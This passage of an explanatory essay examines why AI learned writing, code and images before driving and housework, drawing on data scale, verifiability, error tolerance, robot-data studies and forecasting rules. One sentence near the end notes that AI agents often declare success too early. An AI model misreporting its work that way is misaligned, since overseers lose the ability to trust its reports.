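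The gap has also narrowed. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported in November 2025 that the company had 270,000 hours of data on handling objects, or 31 years, and was adding more than a year's worth every week. Dyna Robotics (2026) claims to have trained a model on over a million hours of video of people at work, or about 114 years. That would make the gap a factor of about 900, although the videos contain no motor commands. Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence, quoted in Wing's *The Data Pyramid in Robotics*, said his company had only ten to a hundred times less data than datasets that mix text and images. Far less data is available outside companies. The largest open dataset of robots performing tasks has 3,500 hours, or about five months, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

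A shortage of data can't be the whole explanation, because a teenager learns to fold shirts without 100,000 years of practice. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) argues that AI systems already use much more data than a brain does, and that brains need less because they have better ways of learning, especially for skills that evolved long ago, such as seeing and moving. If he is right, AI needs a huge number of examples to match people at these skills, but these are the skills for which examples are scarcest.

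### One exercise covers many tasks

Text is also valuable because a model can learn many skills from it through one exercise, predicting the next word. Consider four unfinished sentences:

- The capital of Peru is
- Mia had nine eggs and dropped four, so she was left with
- The French word for bread is
- The soup was cold and the waiter was rude, so I would not

To continue them, a model needs some geography, subtraction, French and an idea of how annoyed diners behave. Nobody has to label them as four different lessons, because the same formula scores every prediction:

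loss = −ln *p*

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave the word that actually came next. If it gave "five" a 2% chance in the sentence about eggs, the loss is 3.9. If training raises that chance to 60%, the loss falls to 0.5. A model that lowers its average loss over trillions of words gets better at both arithmetic and French, because the text contains examples of each. OpenAI put this idea in the title of its 2019 paper on GPT-2, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*.

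Robots had no equivalent exercise, partly because movement has no vocabulary. English speakers typically use about 20,000 words, Goldberg told the podcast 80,000 Hours, and arrange them one after another, while a body can move through space in endlessly many ways. In *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), models trained to control two robot hands predict 32 moments of movement at a time, with 108 numbers for each, or 3,456 in all.

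Robots also differ from one another. The word "cup" is the same in every document, but a command that closes one robot's gripper may not work on a robot with five fingers. *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026) found that simply pooling data from different robots often made performance worse.

Developers build vision-language-action models to reuse what AI has already learned from text and pictures. They take a model trained on both and add a smaller part that produces movements. Physical Intelligence built π0.7 this way from one of Google's language models, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. The company reported that π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time at folding T-shirts with an industrial robot, although the company had collected no folding data on that robot. But π0.7 could not load a sweet potato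 into an air fryer until a person talked it through the steps.

World-action models are closer to next-word prediction. They predict the next few seconds of video together with the movements that would produce them, so they can learn partly from video without motor commands. Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026) describes a test of one such model, Nvidia's GR00T 2, on 50 tasks it had not practised. The model succeeded 40% of the time with no demonstration, 71% with one and 95% with five. However, Nvidia chose the 50 tasks from those on which the model succeeded more than 80% of the time after five demonstrations, so the test excluded tasks it learns badly.

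### A computer can check code

Programming is a verifiable task, which means a machine can check the result quickly and cheaply. If a program should sort a list, a computer can give it 3, 1, 2 and see whether it returns 1, 2, 3. Developers can ask a model for many attempts and use such tests to find one that works. With a hundred attempts at each problem instead of one, the score of OpenAI's early Copilot model rose from 28.8% to 70.2%.

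Developers can also use the tests for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and training makes the successful approaches more likely. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that o1, trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering, did better than 89% of human competitors in simulated programming contests, compared with 11% for its earlier model GPT-4o. The two models may differ in other ways, so reinforcement learning might not account for the whole gain.

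Automatic checks help explain why AI improved so quickly at programming, but not how it first learned to program. OpenAI trained the early Copilot model to predict the next piece of code, without rewarding it for passing tests.

Robots can learn by trial and error too, if they succeed often enough. According to Understanding AI, the robot maker Figure used millions of simulated attempts to teach its humanoid to walk. Hammering a nail is harder to learn this way, because a robot that moves at random may never hit the nail and so never earn a reward. In a 2017 experiment, a simulated robot failed to learn when it got a reward only for finishing the job. It learned in 50 hours with extra rewards for partial progress, and in about six hours with 25 human demonstrations. Checks therefore help most once a system has learned enough from examples to succeed occasionally, and language models had reached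 that point with code by 2021.

### A bad draft costs little

Suppose a letter takes half an hour to write and three minutes to read. If one in ten of a chatbot's drafts is useless, the writer spends three minutes reading each draft and half an hour rewriting each useless one, an average of six minutes a letter. Even if half the drafts are useless, the average is 18 minutes, so the chatbot still saves time.

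Checking a car takes much longer. A person who has to step in when it makes a mistake must watch the road for the whole journey, so a car that fails on one trip in ten saves its owner no time. To save time, it has to be reliable enough that nobody needs to watch.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, examines how hard it is to prove that driverless cars are safe. Human drivers in the United States had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, which is one in 1.3 million miles, or one in 260,000 five-mile trips. To match that rate, a driverless car must complete more than 99.999% of its trips without injuring anyone, whereas a chatbot that writes one bad draft in ten is 90% reliable.

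To show that a car is at least this safe, a company has to drive it a long way. If the car has a chance *r* of an accident in each mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without one is

(1 − *r*)^*n*

To be 95% confident that the car is no worse than people, we need *n* to be large enough that a car with the human rate would have only a 5% chance of getting that far. That makes *n* about 3/*r*.

| Event | How often human drivers had one | Miles a car must drive without one |
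|---|---|---|
| Reported crash | Every 530,000 miles | 1.6 million |
| Reported injury | Every 1.3 million miles | 3.9 million |
| Death | Every 92 million miles | 275 million |

Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026, more than eighteen years after the race through a mock town. Even with no deaths, that would have been nearly four million miles too few to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars kill no more people than human drivers do. Each change to the software also makes the older miles less relevant.

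Household robots fall in between. A badly folded shirt does no harm, but most chores have many steps, and the chance of failure grows with each one. A robot that gets each of twenty steps right 99% of the time completes the chore 82% of the time. At 95% per step, that falls to 36%. According to The Robot Report, Generalist AI said of a later model, GEN-1, that some tasks need success rates above 99% to be useful in practice.

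Physical tasks that leave little room for error also need more data to learn. In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to put a peg in a hole. Based on their fitted curves, doubling the number of demonstrations cut failures by about 39% when there were 10 millimetres to spare, but by only about 12% when there were 4.

### Software reaches its users at once

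OpenAI could offer ChatGPT to anyone with a browser. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users two months after its release. To expand to a new place, a driverless taxi company needs cars, depots, cleaners and a permit. If each car gave 20 rides a day, the company would need about 5.7 million cars to give one ride a week to as many people as used ChatGPT weekly in October 2025.

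Tesla's experience suggests that unreliable software delayed driverless cars more than hardware or permits did. In October 2016 Tesla began selling cars with all the hardware it said they would need to drive themselves. It sold millions of them and sends them new software over the internet, which solved most of the problem of distributing a self-driving system. In 2025, however, their owners still had to watch the road.

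### Testing the causes against each other

Some capabilities have one advantage and lack another, which helps show how much each cause matters.

| | Recorded examples | Learns by predicting raw data | Automatic check | Tolerates mistakes | Spreads as software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Many | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Programming | Many | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Images and music | Many | Yes, or by similar methods | No | Yes | Yes |
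| Mathematics | Fewer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Driving | Many, held by companies | Partly | Partly, in simulation | No | Only to cars with the right hardware |
| Housework | Few | Only recently | Rarely | Partly | No |

Image generation is evidence against the idea that some capabilities came early because computers can check the results. No computer test can settle whether a picture is good, yet OpenAI showed pictures generated from text descriptions five months before GitHub released a preview of Copilot, its coding assistant.

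In mathematics, automatic checks may help make up for a shortage of written examples. People write far fewer proofs than emails or web pages, and they often leave out steps they find obvious. But a computer can check a numerical answer, or a proof in a formal language such as Lean, so developers can use reinforcement learning. AI matched the best contestants in the Putnam mathematics competition about four years after it could write simple code. Part of that delay may be because Putnam problems are much harder than simple coding tasks such as sorting a list.

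Driving had plenty of data. A car's computer can record camera images together with the steering and braking, a combination that other robots lack. Low tolerance for error best explains why driverless cars took so long to go from demonstration to product. Together with the cost of cars and permits, it also explains most of the delay in wide use.

Data doesn't explain why driving was demonstrated first. The cars in the 2007 race relied heavily on maps, sensors and planning methods that engineers had designed by hand. Goldberg thinks such engineering still contributes to Waymo's success. Nobody had managed to write comparable rules for good prose or for drawing whatever a person describes. GPT-3, the first DALL·E and Copilot appeared within about thirteen months of each other, which suggests a common cause. The obvious candidates are large collections of recorded examples and training methods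 that could use them without human labels.

Distribution explains only wide use. It has no bearing on whether a laboratory can make something work once.

### Did anyone say so before 2020?

These explanations are easier to give in hindsight. Five causes that can each be present or absent give 32 combinations, and the table has only six capabilities, so someone could use them to explain almost any order. If robots had been doing the laundry by 2020 while computers still couldn't write a letter, people might have said that simulation gave robots unlimited practice and that language obviously required common sense.

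However, several people described the causes in advance. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), by the Google researchers Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira, argued that machine translation and speech recognition had succeeded because people already produced translations and transcripts for their own needs, even though the tasks were harder than many others. OpenAI described the value of next-word prediction in 2019. In *Genetic Programming* (1992), John Koza improved small programs automatically by running them on test cases and keeping the best. Brundage and the RAND researchers both wrote about rare but serious failures before 2017. The advantage of software over hardware appears in Tegmark's story, whose characters choose digital products to avoid slow manufacturing.

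These writers mostly dealt with one cause each, and a prediction based on one cause could easily be wrong. Someone convinced in 2016 that data mattered most might have expected driverless cars to come first, because carmakers were recording so many miles of driving. The early statements are good evidence that the causes are real, but they don't show that anyone could have combined the causes to predict the right order.

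### Does more robot data help?

Researchers can still test the data explanation. If a lack of data holds robots back, they should improve as companies collect more. Roboticists disagree about how much additional data will help. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes a formal debate they held in May 2025 on whether data will solve robotics.

Most results from 2025 and 2026 show steady but often slow improvement. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025), a robot model's average score rose from 0.47 with 100,000 demonstrations to 0.58 with a million, where 1 is perfect. Ten times as much data reduced the shortfall from 0.53 to 0.42. At that rate, halving the shortfall would take roughly a thousand times as much data. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) found that success rates kept rising as real robot data grew from 3,000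 to 20,000 hours.

The Chinese company Xiaomi reported a larger gain from recordings that people made with handheld grippers. According to The Decoder's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1 shows that more data beats bigger models when training robots*, the success rate in unfamiliar places rose from about 25% to 75% as the company increased its training data towards 100,000 hours.

*GE-Act 2.0* (AgiBot Research Team, 2026), from a Chinese robot maker, is one of the more detailed tests. The team gave two kinds of robot 100 tasks, using rooms and objects that were not in the training data.

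| Hours of data in the final training stage | Success, robot with most of the data | Success, robot with under 2% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 17.1% | 13.4% |
| 1,200 | 22.6% | 21.0% |
| 5,000 | 27.3% | 23.5% |
| 30,000 | 44.1% | 31.1% |

The second robot improved a good deal although nearly all the data came from other sources, so pooling data can work when developers do it carefully. The team didn't use the same amount of computing for every model, so the data may not explain all of the improvement. More data also didn't help the robots with zips. They failed in all 240 attempts to open or close one, and the whole collection contained only 16.4 hours of examples of the task.

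Evidence about videos of people is more mixed. When Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) increased the video from 1,000 to 20,000 hours in *EgoScale*, prediction errors fell steadily and real robots did better. Yuan and colleagues kept the robot data fixed and used a hundred times as much human video, but success in simulated kitchens rose only from 38.3% to 43.8% for one type of model and from 39.6% to 45.4% for another. With more video, the models predicted wrist positions better, but their predictions of finger movements did not consistently improve.

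The two results are compatible. Yuan and colleagues had at most about 1,850 hours of human video, less than a tenth of the largest amount in *EgoScale*. They also measured errors on robot hands, while Zheng and colleagues measured them on human hands. But if the result for fingers holds at larger scales, video of people may not be enough to teach robots the fiddly parts of housework.

Many of these figures come from companies that sell robots or robot models. *Physical AI* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that controlled studies are still rare and that nobody has established a dependable link between lower prediction errors and success at real tasks. Robots do seem to improve with more data, as the explanation implies, but how much data they need is still unknown.

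Generalist AI's results suggest that data still limits robotics, although the company titled part of its announcement "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". Its smallest models stopped improving as it added data, but its larger ones kept getting better, so more data would presumably have improved them further.

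## Can any rule tell which capability will come next?

No one has yet shown that a rule for ordering AI capabilities works on cases its inventor hadn't already seen. Erdil looks at how evolution shaped human skills, Jason Wei at how easily a computer can check the results, and the research organisation METR at separate trends for different kinds of task. Arvind Narayanan would rather give up predicting breakthroughs and prepare for technologies that already exist. Erdil's and Wei's rules both suggest that AI will take over much of AI research before it takes over plumbing. The two rules give different predictions for writing novels and managing companies, so those tasks would be better tests.

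### Evolution, human differences and data

In December 2024, Erdil agreed with Moravec that skills that evolved long ago are hard to copy, but explained it differently. Moravec had written as if the brain came with a billion years of experience stored in it. Erdil estimates that the brain's 100 trillion connections hold about 100 terabytes of information, while the human genome holds about 400 megabytes, about 250,000 times less. A child can therefore inherit the layout of a brain and an efficient way of learning to catch a ball, but not the skill itself.

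Erdil expects people to have the most efficient learning methods for skills that are old and that made a large difference to survival. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Communication is old, but an animal gains little from communicating well if the animals around it can't, so selection for it was weak before humans evolved. The reasoning that separates people from chimpanzees is too recent to meet the first condition.

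Erdil suggests judging how strongly evolution has worked on a skill by comparing an average person with the best people after the same amount of practice. Strong selection makes people similar. Nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as anyone else's, but one mathematician may well produce ten times as much as another. A large gap is therefore a sign that AI will learn the task early.

One reader objected that Olympic gymnasts are far better than almost anyone else could become. Another replied that gymnastics isn't an ancient skill in the way walking is. An ordinary thirty-year-old can walk a marathon in about nine hours, 4.5 times as long as the fastest runners take, but would lose to a chess champion even with 4.5 times the champion's thinking time.

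Erdil's other ingredient is data, because machines can make up for worse learning methods with more examples. He concluded that AI would take over four kinds of work relatively early:

- abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, including AI research
- software engineering
- art that needs no physical skill, such as novels, music and digital pictures
- large parts of senior management, where law and custom might keep people in the posts

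He expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later. Teachers and pharmacists also work in person, but he didn't think this would protect them, because their jobs need little dexterity.

Someone who applied this rule in 2016 would have put writing, code and pictures ahead of driving and housework. That order was correct for wide use, and also for products in the case of housework. But driverless cars came before chatbots as a demonstration and as a product, and Erdil doesn't specify which stage he means.

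The ten survey tasks from 2016 allow a broader check of Erdil's rule, which puts the essay, the code, the song, the bestseller, the Putnam and the theorems ahead of laundry, LEGO, the 5 km race and truck driving. If theorems count as unmet, the order is known for 15 of the 24 pairs this creates, and the rule gets 12 right. That is much better than the researchers did, but Erdil wrote when AI could already produce the essay and the code. Without those two tasks, the rule gets only four of seven pairs right.

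All three mistakes come from the race. Running is one of the oldest human skills, yet robots learned it before AI wrote a bestseller, partly because engineers could simulate millions of attempts. Erdil could reply that simulation provides plentiful data. But he doesn't say how much weight to give each factor, so a forecaster has to decide which matters more when evolution and data lead to different predictions.

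If robots were doing most of the work of plumbers and mechanics while software companies still needed people for most of their programming, that would be strong evidence against Erdil's rule. Schaal's index, which applies the rule to whole occupations, has not yet been tested against later events.

### Did anyone test Moravec's paradox?

In January 2026 Narayanan argued in an essay for Normal Tech that nobody had tested Moravec's paradox. Testing it would mean measuring how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI, then plotting one against the other. He thinks the paradox looks true only because researchers ignore the many tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright a picture is, and the many that are hard for both, such as reading an undeciphered ancient script or predicting share prices.

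Suppose ten tasks are easy for both people and machines, ten are hard for both, ten are easy only for people, and ten are easy only for machines. Across all forty, knowing how hard a task is for people doesn't help predict how hard it is for machines. But if researchers ignore the twenty tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, every remaining task is easy for one and hard for the other, and Moravec's paradox looks like a law. A forum post, *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*, similarly argues that the two kinds of difficulty are unrelated, not opposite.

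Erdil's version partly escapes this objection. He wrote that human and machine difficulty are weakly correlated at best, so he doesn't need them to be opposites. His rule also fits many of the neglected tasks. Noughts and crosses is a recent invention, and a computer can play unlimited practice games, so AI should have mastered it early, as it did. Undeciphered scripts offer very few examples, so AI should take longer to read them. Erdil compares AI with the human brain, so his argument covers only tasks that people can do. This excludes predicting share prices, which hardly anyone can do reliably. Otherwise it would look like a counterexample, because trading is new and the data is plentiful.

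The complaint about testing applies to him too, and he called his own picture speculative. A fair test would draw tasks at random from a database such as O*NET, have people rate each task's evolutionary age, human variation and available data, and then wait for the results.

Narayanan also doubts that reasoning is a separate skill that carries over from closed puzzles to law or scientific research, which challenges the first item on Erdil's list. AI's results in mathematics don't settle whether it carries over, because proofs, like puzzles, have fixed rules.

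His more practical warning is that people who believe the paradox may take false comfort from it and assume that robots can't improve suddenly. Vision was a standard example of something hard for AI until it improved suddenly around 2012. The main scientific ideas behind that improvement dated from the 1980s, before Moravec published his book, but researchers had only just begun to run them on graphics chips. Robotics could have a similar breakthrough.

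Something similar happened on a small scale in autumn 2026. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers let OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra control robots without training it on the tasks. In one simulated test, RoboLab-120, Astra succeeded 66.3% of the time, compared with 51.0% for the best system built for robots. In another, RoboDojo, it scored 22.48%, while a model from the previous generation scored 0.88% with the same controls.

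Astra still did badly on broader tests. It completed 19% of tasks in RobotWorld and none of that benchmark's eleven locomotion tasks. Many simulations also pause while the model thinks, whereas events in a real kitchen continue. In one evaluation on a real robot, tasks took about 100 times as long as they took a person. These results don't show that housework robots are imminent, but a 25-fold improvement between two generations is a good reason not to assume that robots will improve slowly.

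### Data and checking

Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposed that the easier a task is to verify, the more easily AI will learn it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check. An essay full of factual claims can take longer to check than to write. The gap is even wider for a diet, which anyone can invent in a sentence but which takes years to test.

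Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train on:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- checking a solution takes seconds
- a computer can check many solutions at once
- the check closely tracks real quality
- solutions can be ranked from worse to better

He predicted that within a few years AI would solve any solvable problem that has all five properties. His example is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven smaller ones. Google's AlphaEvolve, a program that generates and tests many candidate solutions, made progress on this problem.

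Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called verifiability the most predictive feature of the new way of programming, which updates the economists' old theory. Programmers no longer have to specify how to do a task if they can specify how to recognise success and let training find a method.

Wei's main evidence has the same weakness that Narayanan found in Moravec's paradox. Wei points out that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that nearly all popular benchmarks are easy to check. But researchers rarely adopt a benchmark they can't check, so there are few hard-to-check tasks for comparison.

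In 2016, a forecaster who considered only how easily results can be checked would have expected games, programming and competition mathematics to come early, and essays and pictures to come late. That would have been a good forecast for the Putnam mathematics competition, which the surveyed researchers didn't expect for decades, but a bad one for essays and pictures. The rule improves if it also considers how much data is available, since people had already produced vast amounts of text and images. But it would then wrongly suggest that driverless cars would come early, because carmakers also had plenty of data and the rule ignores how much harm a mistake can do.

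People were still better than programs at *Angry Birds* in 2022, which is hard to explain with Wei's rule. The game has all five properties, because a program gets a score after every level and can play as often as its developers like. But large laboratories had mostly not worked on it, so people's lead may only show that somebody has to want a problem solved.

By this rule, software, mathematics and the parts of AI research in which a computer can measure whether a new model does better should come next, and drug discovery should come later. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, one researcher pointed out that proving a new drug works can take months or years of laboratory tests. Narayanan, who doubts many of AI researchers' other predictions, also thinks the lack of fast, accurate feedback may limit AI in law.

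The phrase "possible to solve" makes Wei's law hard to refute, because he could say that any task AI fails at is impossible. A fairer test would use only tasks that people already do well. If several of these tasks had all five properties and AI still couldn't do them by about 2030, despite serious effort by large laboratories, his prediction would have failed. Forecasters also have to allow for tasks becoming easier to verify, since Wei notes that researchers can write an answer key or a set of tests.

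### A separate trend for each kind of task

METR measures AI progress in software by the length of the tasks a model can do, counted in the time a human expert would need. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that the longest horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019 to 2025, and has doubled every 89 days since 2024.

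In July 2025 METR compared software with other kinds of work, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* summarises the result as similar exponential trends at very different levels. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports that horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software but growing at similar rates. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to mathematical puzzles from a website, which people solve by writing short programs.

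| Kind of task | Latest level | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software (METR) | About 16 hours or more by May 2026, the limit of METR's tasks | 89 days since 2024 |
| Mathematical puzzles (*Project Euler*) | 4.28 hours in March 2026 | About 75 days |
| Using a computer screen (METR) | 40 to 100 times shorter than software in 2025 | Similar to software |

If two kinds of task have the same doubling time *D*, and one horizon is *k* times longer than the other, the shorter one lags by

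*D* × log₂ *k*

A gap of 40 to 100 times is between 5.3 and 6.6 doublings. If each doubling takes 89 days, computer use would reach a given level 16 to 19 months after software. If each takes 196 days, the delay would be nearly three years or longer. Unlike Erdil's and Wei's rules, this rule therefore lets forecasters estimate the delay between capabilities as well as their order.

The order holds only while the growth rates stay similar. *Think Fast* (2026) measured models that had to answer without writing out their reasoning, and found doubling times that ranged from 246 to 387 days across categories. If that difference lasted, it would eventually reverse the order of some capabilities, but it may be noise, because several categories contained few benchmarks.

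The reliability a user needs can also change the order. According to Epoch AI, the best model of early 2025 had a horizon of about an hour at 50% reliability but only 15 minutes at 80%. A simple formula fits both figures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + *t* / *h*)

Here *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the 50% horizon. If *h* is 60 minutes, the model would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 36 seconds, although METR has too little data at such high success rates to confirm this. Work with long horizons can therefore become a product later than work with short horizons if its customers tolerate fewer mistakes, which is why a 50% horizon means little for driving.

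In 2016 this method would have favoured driving, which had a visible record of improvement when writing did not. Progress in one domain can also badly mislead a forecaster about another. For example, Epoch AI cites a rough calculation that a horizon based on chess would have reached hours or days in the early 1990s, when computers could do almost no office work.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) suggests that the time a task takes a person may not be the best measure of difficulty for physical tasks. A person folds a shirt in seconds and spends hours on a tax return, but the shirt is harder for a machine. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* still recommends using human time to measure how much work a robot can take on. For now, the method predicts that computer use will follow software, and forecasters could reject it if the gap between the two widened steadily for several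 years.

### Preparing for what already exists

Narayanan argues that society doesn't need to predict breakthroughs, because new technology spreads slowly. Factories took about 40 years to replace steam with electric power. The company that became Waymo began testing driverless cars on public roads more than 15 years ago, so governments had time to work out how to compensate drivers. He complains that they mostly wasted that time, and that people are now proposing bans on driverless cars and trucks that are already on the road.

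A government following this advice in 2016 would have prepared for driverless cars and, since Google's service already had hundreds of millions of users, machine translation. It would not have prepared for essay-writing until GPT-3 appeared in 2020. Schools would then have had two and a half years before ChatGPT's release, and generative AI was in wide use less than two years after that. This is much less warning than drivers have had. It is enough time for a school to rewrite its homework rules, but not for a university to redesign a degree and teach a class through to graduation.

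Narayanan could reply that even in 2024 people used generative AI for only a small share of their working hours, so its economic effects were still slow. His advice is weakest for capabilities that could do harm before they are widely used. If a program can break into a power grid, its first successful attack matters even if few people have the program.

A capability that went from first demonstration to large effects on jobs within a year or so would count against the advice. None of the six families covered here has moved that fast.

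### Which methods have researchers validated?

Epoch AI reviewed research up to 2023 on predicting automation and divided the methods into three groups. Some researchers score the features of tasks (Frey and Osborne), some match tasks with patents (Webb), and others survey experts. Only surveys give dates, and the 2016 survey did about as well as chance at ordering its ten tasks.

Scores of jobs' exposure to AI hardly agree with each other. Among the measures designed for AI that Epoch AI could compare, Felten's and Brynjolfsson's agreed most closely, yet one explained only 8% of the variation in the other. The scores can't all be good rankings of which jobs AI will affect first, though they could all be useful if each measured a different aspect of automation.

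Some evidence supports three of the sets of scores, Webb's, Felten's and Brynjolfsson's. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues studied job advertisements and found that companies with more work exposed to AI hired more AI specialists and fewer people for exposed jobs. The result held with all three, though less firmly with Brynjolfsson's.

Epoch AI also compared the methods with case studies of AI at work. An AI assistant made customer support staff 14% more productive, programmers using Copilot finished a test task 55% faster, and online demand for human translation fell by about 30% in languages where Google had introduced AI translation. Eloundou's ratings fit these cases best, but her team designed them with existing language models in mind. Felten's and Webb's scores also fit fairly well, which is more impressive because both came out before ChatGPT.

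All these case studies concern office work in which AI was already useful. They give some reason to trust Felten's and Webb's scores within office work, but they can't show whether any method correctly ranks office work against physical work.

### Robots or automated AI research?

Forecasters tend to give separate dates for robots and for automated AI research, which makes it hard to tell which they expect first. One researcher at a leading AI company, interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D*, assumed for planning that time horizons would keep doubling every four months, and thought a 40-hour horizon might be five doublings, or about 20 months, away. A model with that horizon could do a week's work half the time, which is still well short of running a research programme. A harder milestone from the interviews is for AI to think of a new way to refine a trained model and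 show that it works at large scale.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, is much more sceptical about robots. In March 2025, he published forecasts that run to 1 January 2036 in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*. His update, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, lists humanoid robots as one of its five subjects. In a separate essay, he argues that today's humanoids won't learn to be dexterous despite the huge sums investors are spending on them.

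His doubts about hands deserve to be taken seriously because several companies train robots on video of people at work, and video doesn't record what the fingers feel. This may be one reason more video didn't consistently improve predictions of finger movements in Yuan and colleagues' experiments. Astra's results also fit his doubts, since precise handling and sustained contact with objects remain among its main weaknesses.

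These forecasts, like Erdil's and Wei's rules, suggest that AI will do long pieces of research before robots have skilled hands. But the researchers surveyed in 2023 expected robots to be able to wire a house two years before AI could carry out and write up a machine learning study. The two capabilities may also arrive close together, because general models now control robots, and an AI that sped up research on those models could speed up robotics too.

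### Writing an order forecast that someone can score

Most of the disputes about who predicted what come from vague forecasts. A forecast such as "AI will do research before robots do housework" can never clearly fail, because its author can later choose what counts as research, housework or doing. A forecaster can prevent this by naming the pair of tasks, the stage of arrival, the judge and a probability, along with a deadline. For example:

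- **Pair:** an AI system carries out a machine learning study from a one-page brief, or a robot folds twenty loads of mixed laundry in homes its maker has never visited.
- **Stage:** first demonstration for both, with no human help after the start.
- **Judge:** three outside experts, named in advance, who see the full records and decide by majority.
- **Probability:** by the end of 2032, a 70% chance that the study comes first, 15% that the laundry does and 15% that neither happens.

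A reader can score this forecast with the Brier score, extended to three outcomes. The score is the sum of the squared differences between each outcome's forecast probability and its result (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. The forecast scores 0.135 if the study comes first, and 1.235 if the laundry comes first or neither happens. Giving each outcome a one-third chance would score 0.67 whatever happened, so compared with that, a confident forecast loses more when it is wrong than it gains when it is right. The percentages here only illustrate the arithmetic.

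The judge needs detailed conditions because small changes in them can greatly affect a result. Astra's reported success rate on the RoboDojo tests ranges from 22.48% to 85.0%, depending on the tools, guidance, examples and number of steps researchers allowed. Another system's score fell from 47.1% to 1.0% when researchers applied the benchmark's own step limit. The judge also can't rely on the system's own report of success, because AI agents often declare success too early.

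Forecasters should also expect some questions to become outdated. Brooks has published dated predictions since 2018 and scored them every January, which few others have done. He predicted that no robot able to help elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, would appear before 2028. But in 2026 he dropped his long prediction tables in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, partly because many technologies had developed in ways nobody expected.

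One pair can't validate a rule. A rule that gets 70% of pairs right would have to be tested on about 25 unrelated pairs for its score to be two standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing. Pairs that share a task add less information, so in practice the test would need more.

Pairs of capabilities are most informative when the rules predict different orders. One such pair is writing a bestselling novel and building any LEGO set with a robot. Erdil would expect the novel first, because people differ widely in their ability to write one and there are plenty of examples. Wei's rule favours the LEGO set, because a camera can compare the finished model with the picture on the box. AI research and plumbing are a poor pair for comparing Erdil with Wei, since both would put AI research first.
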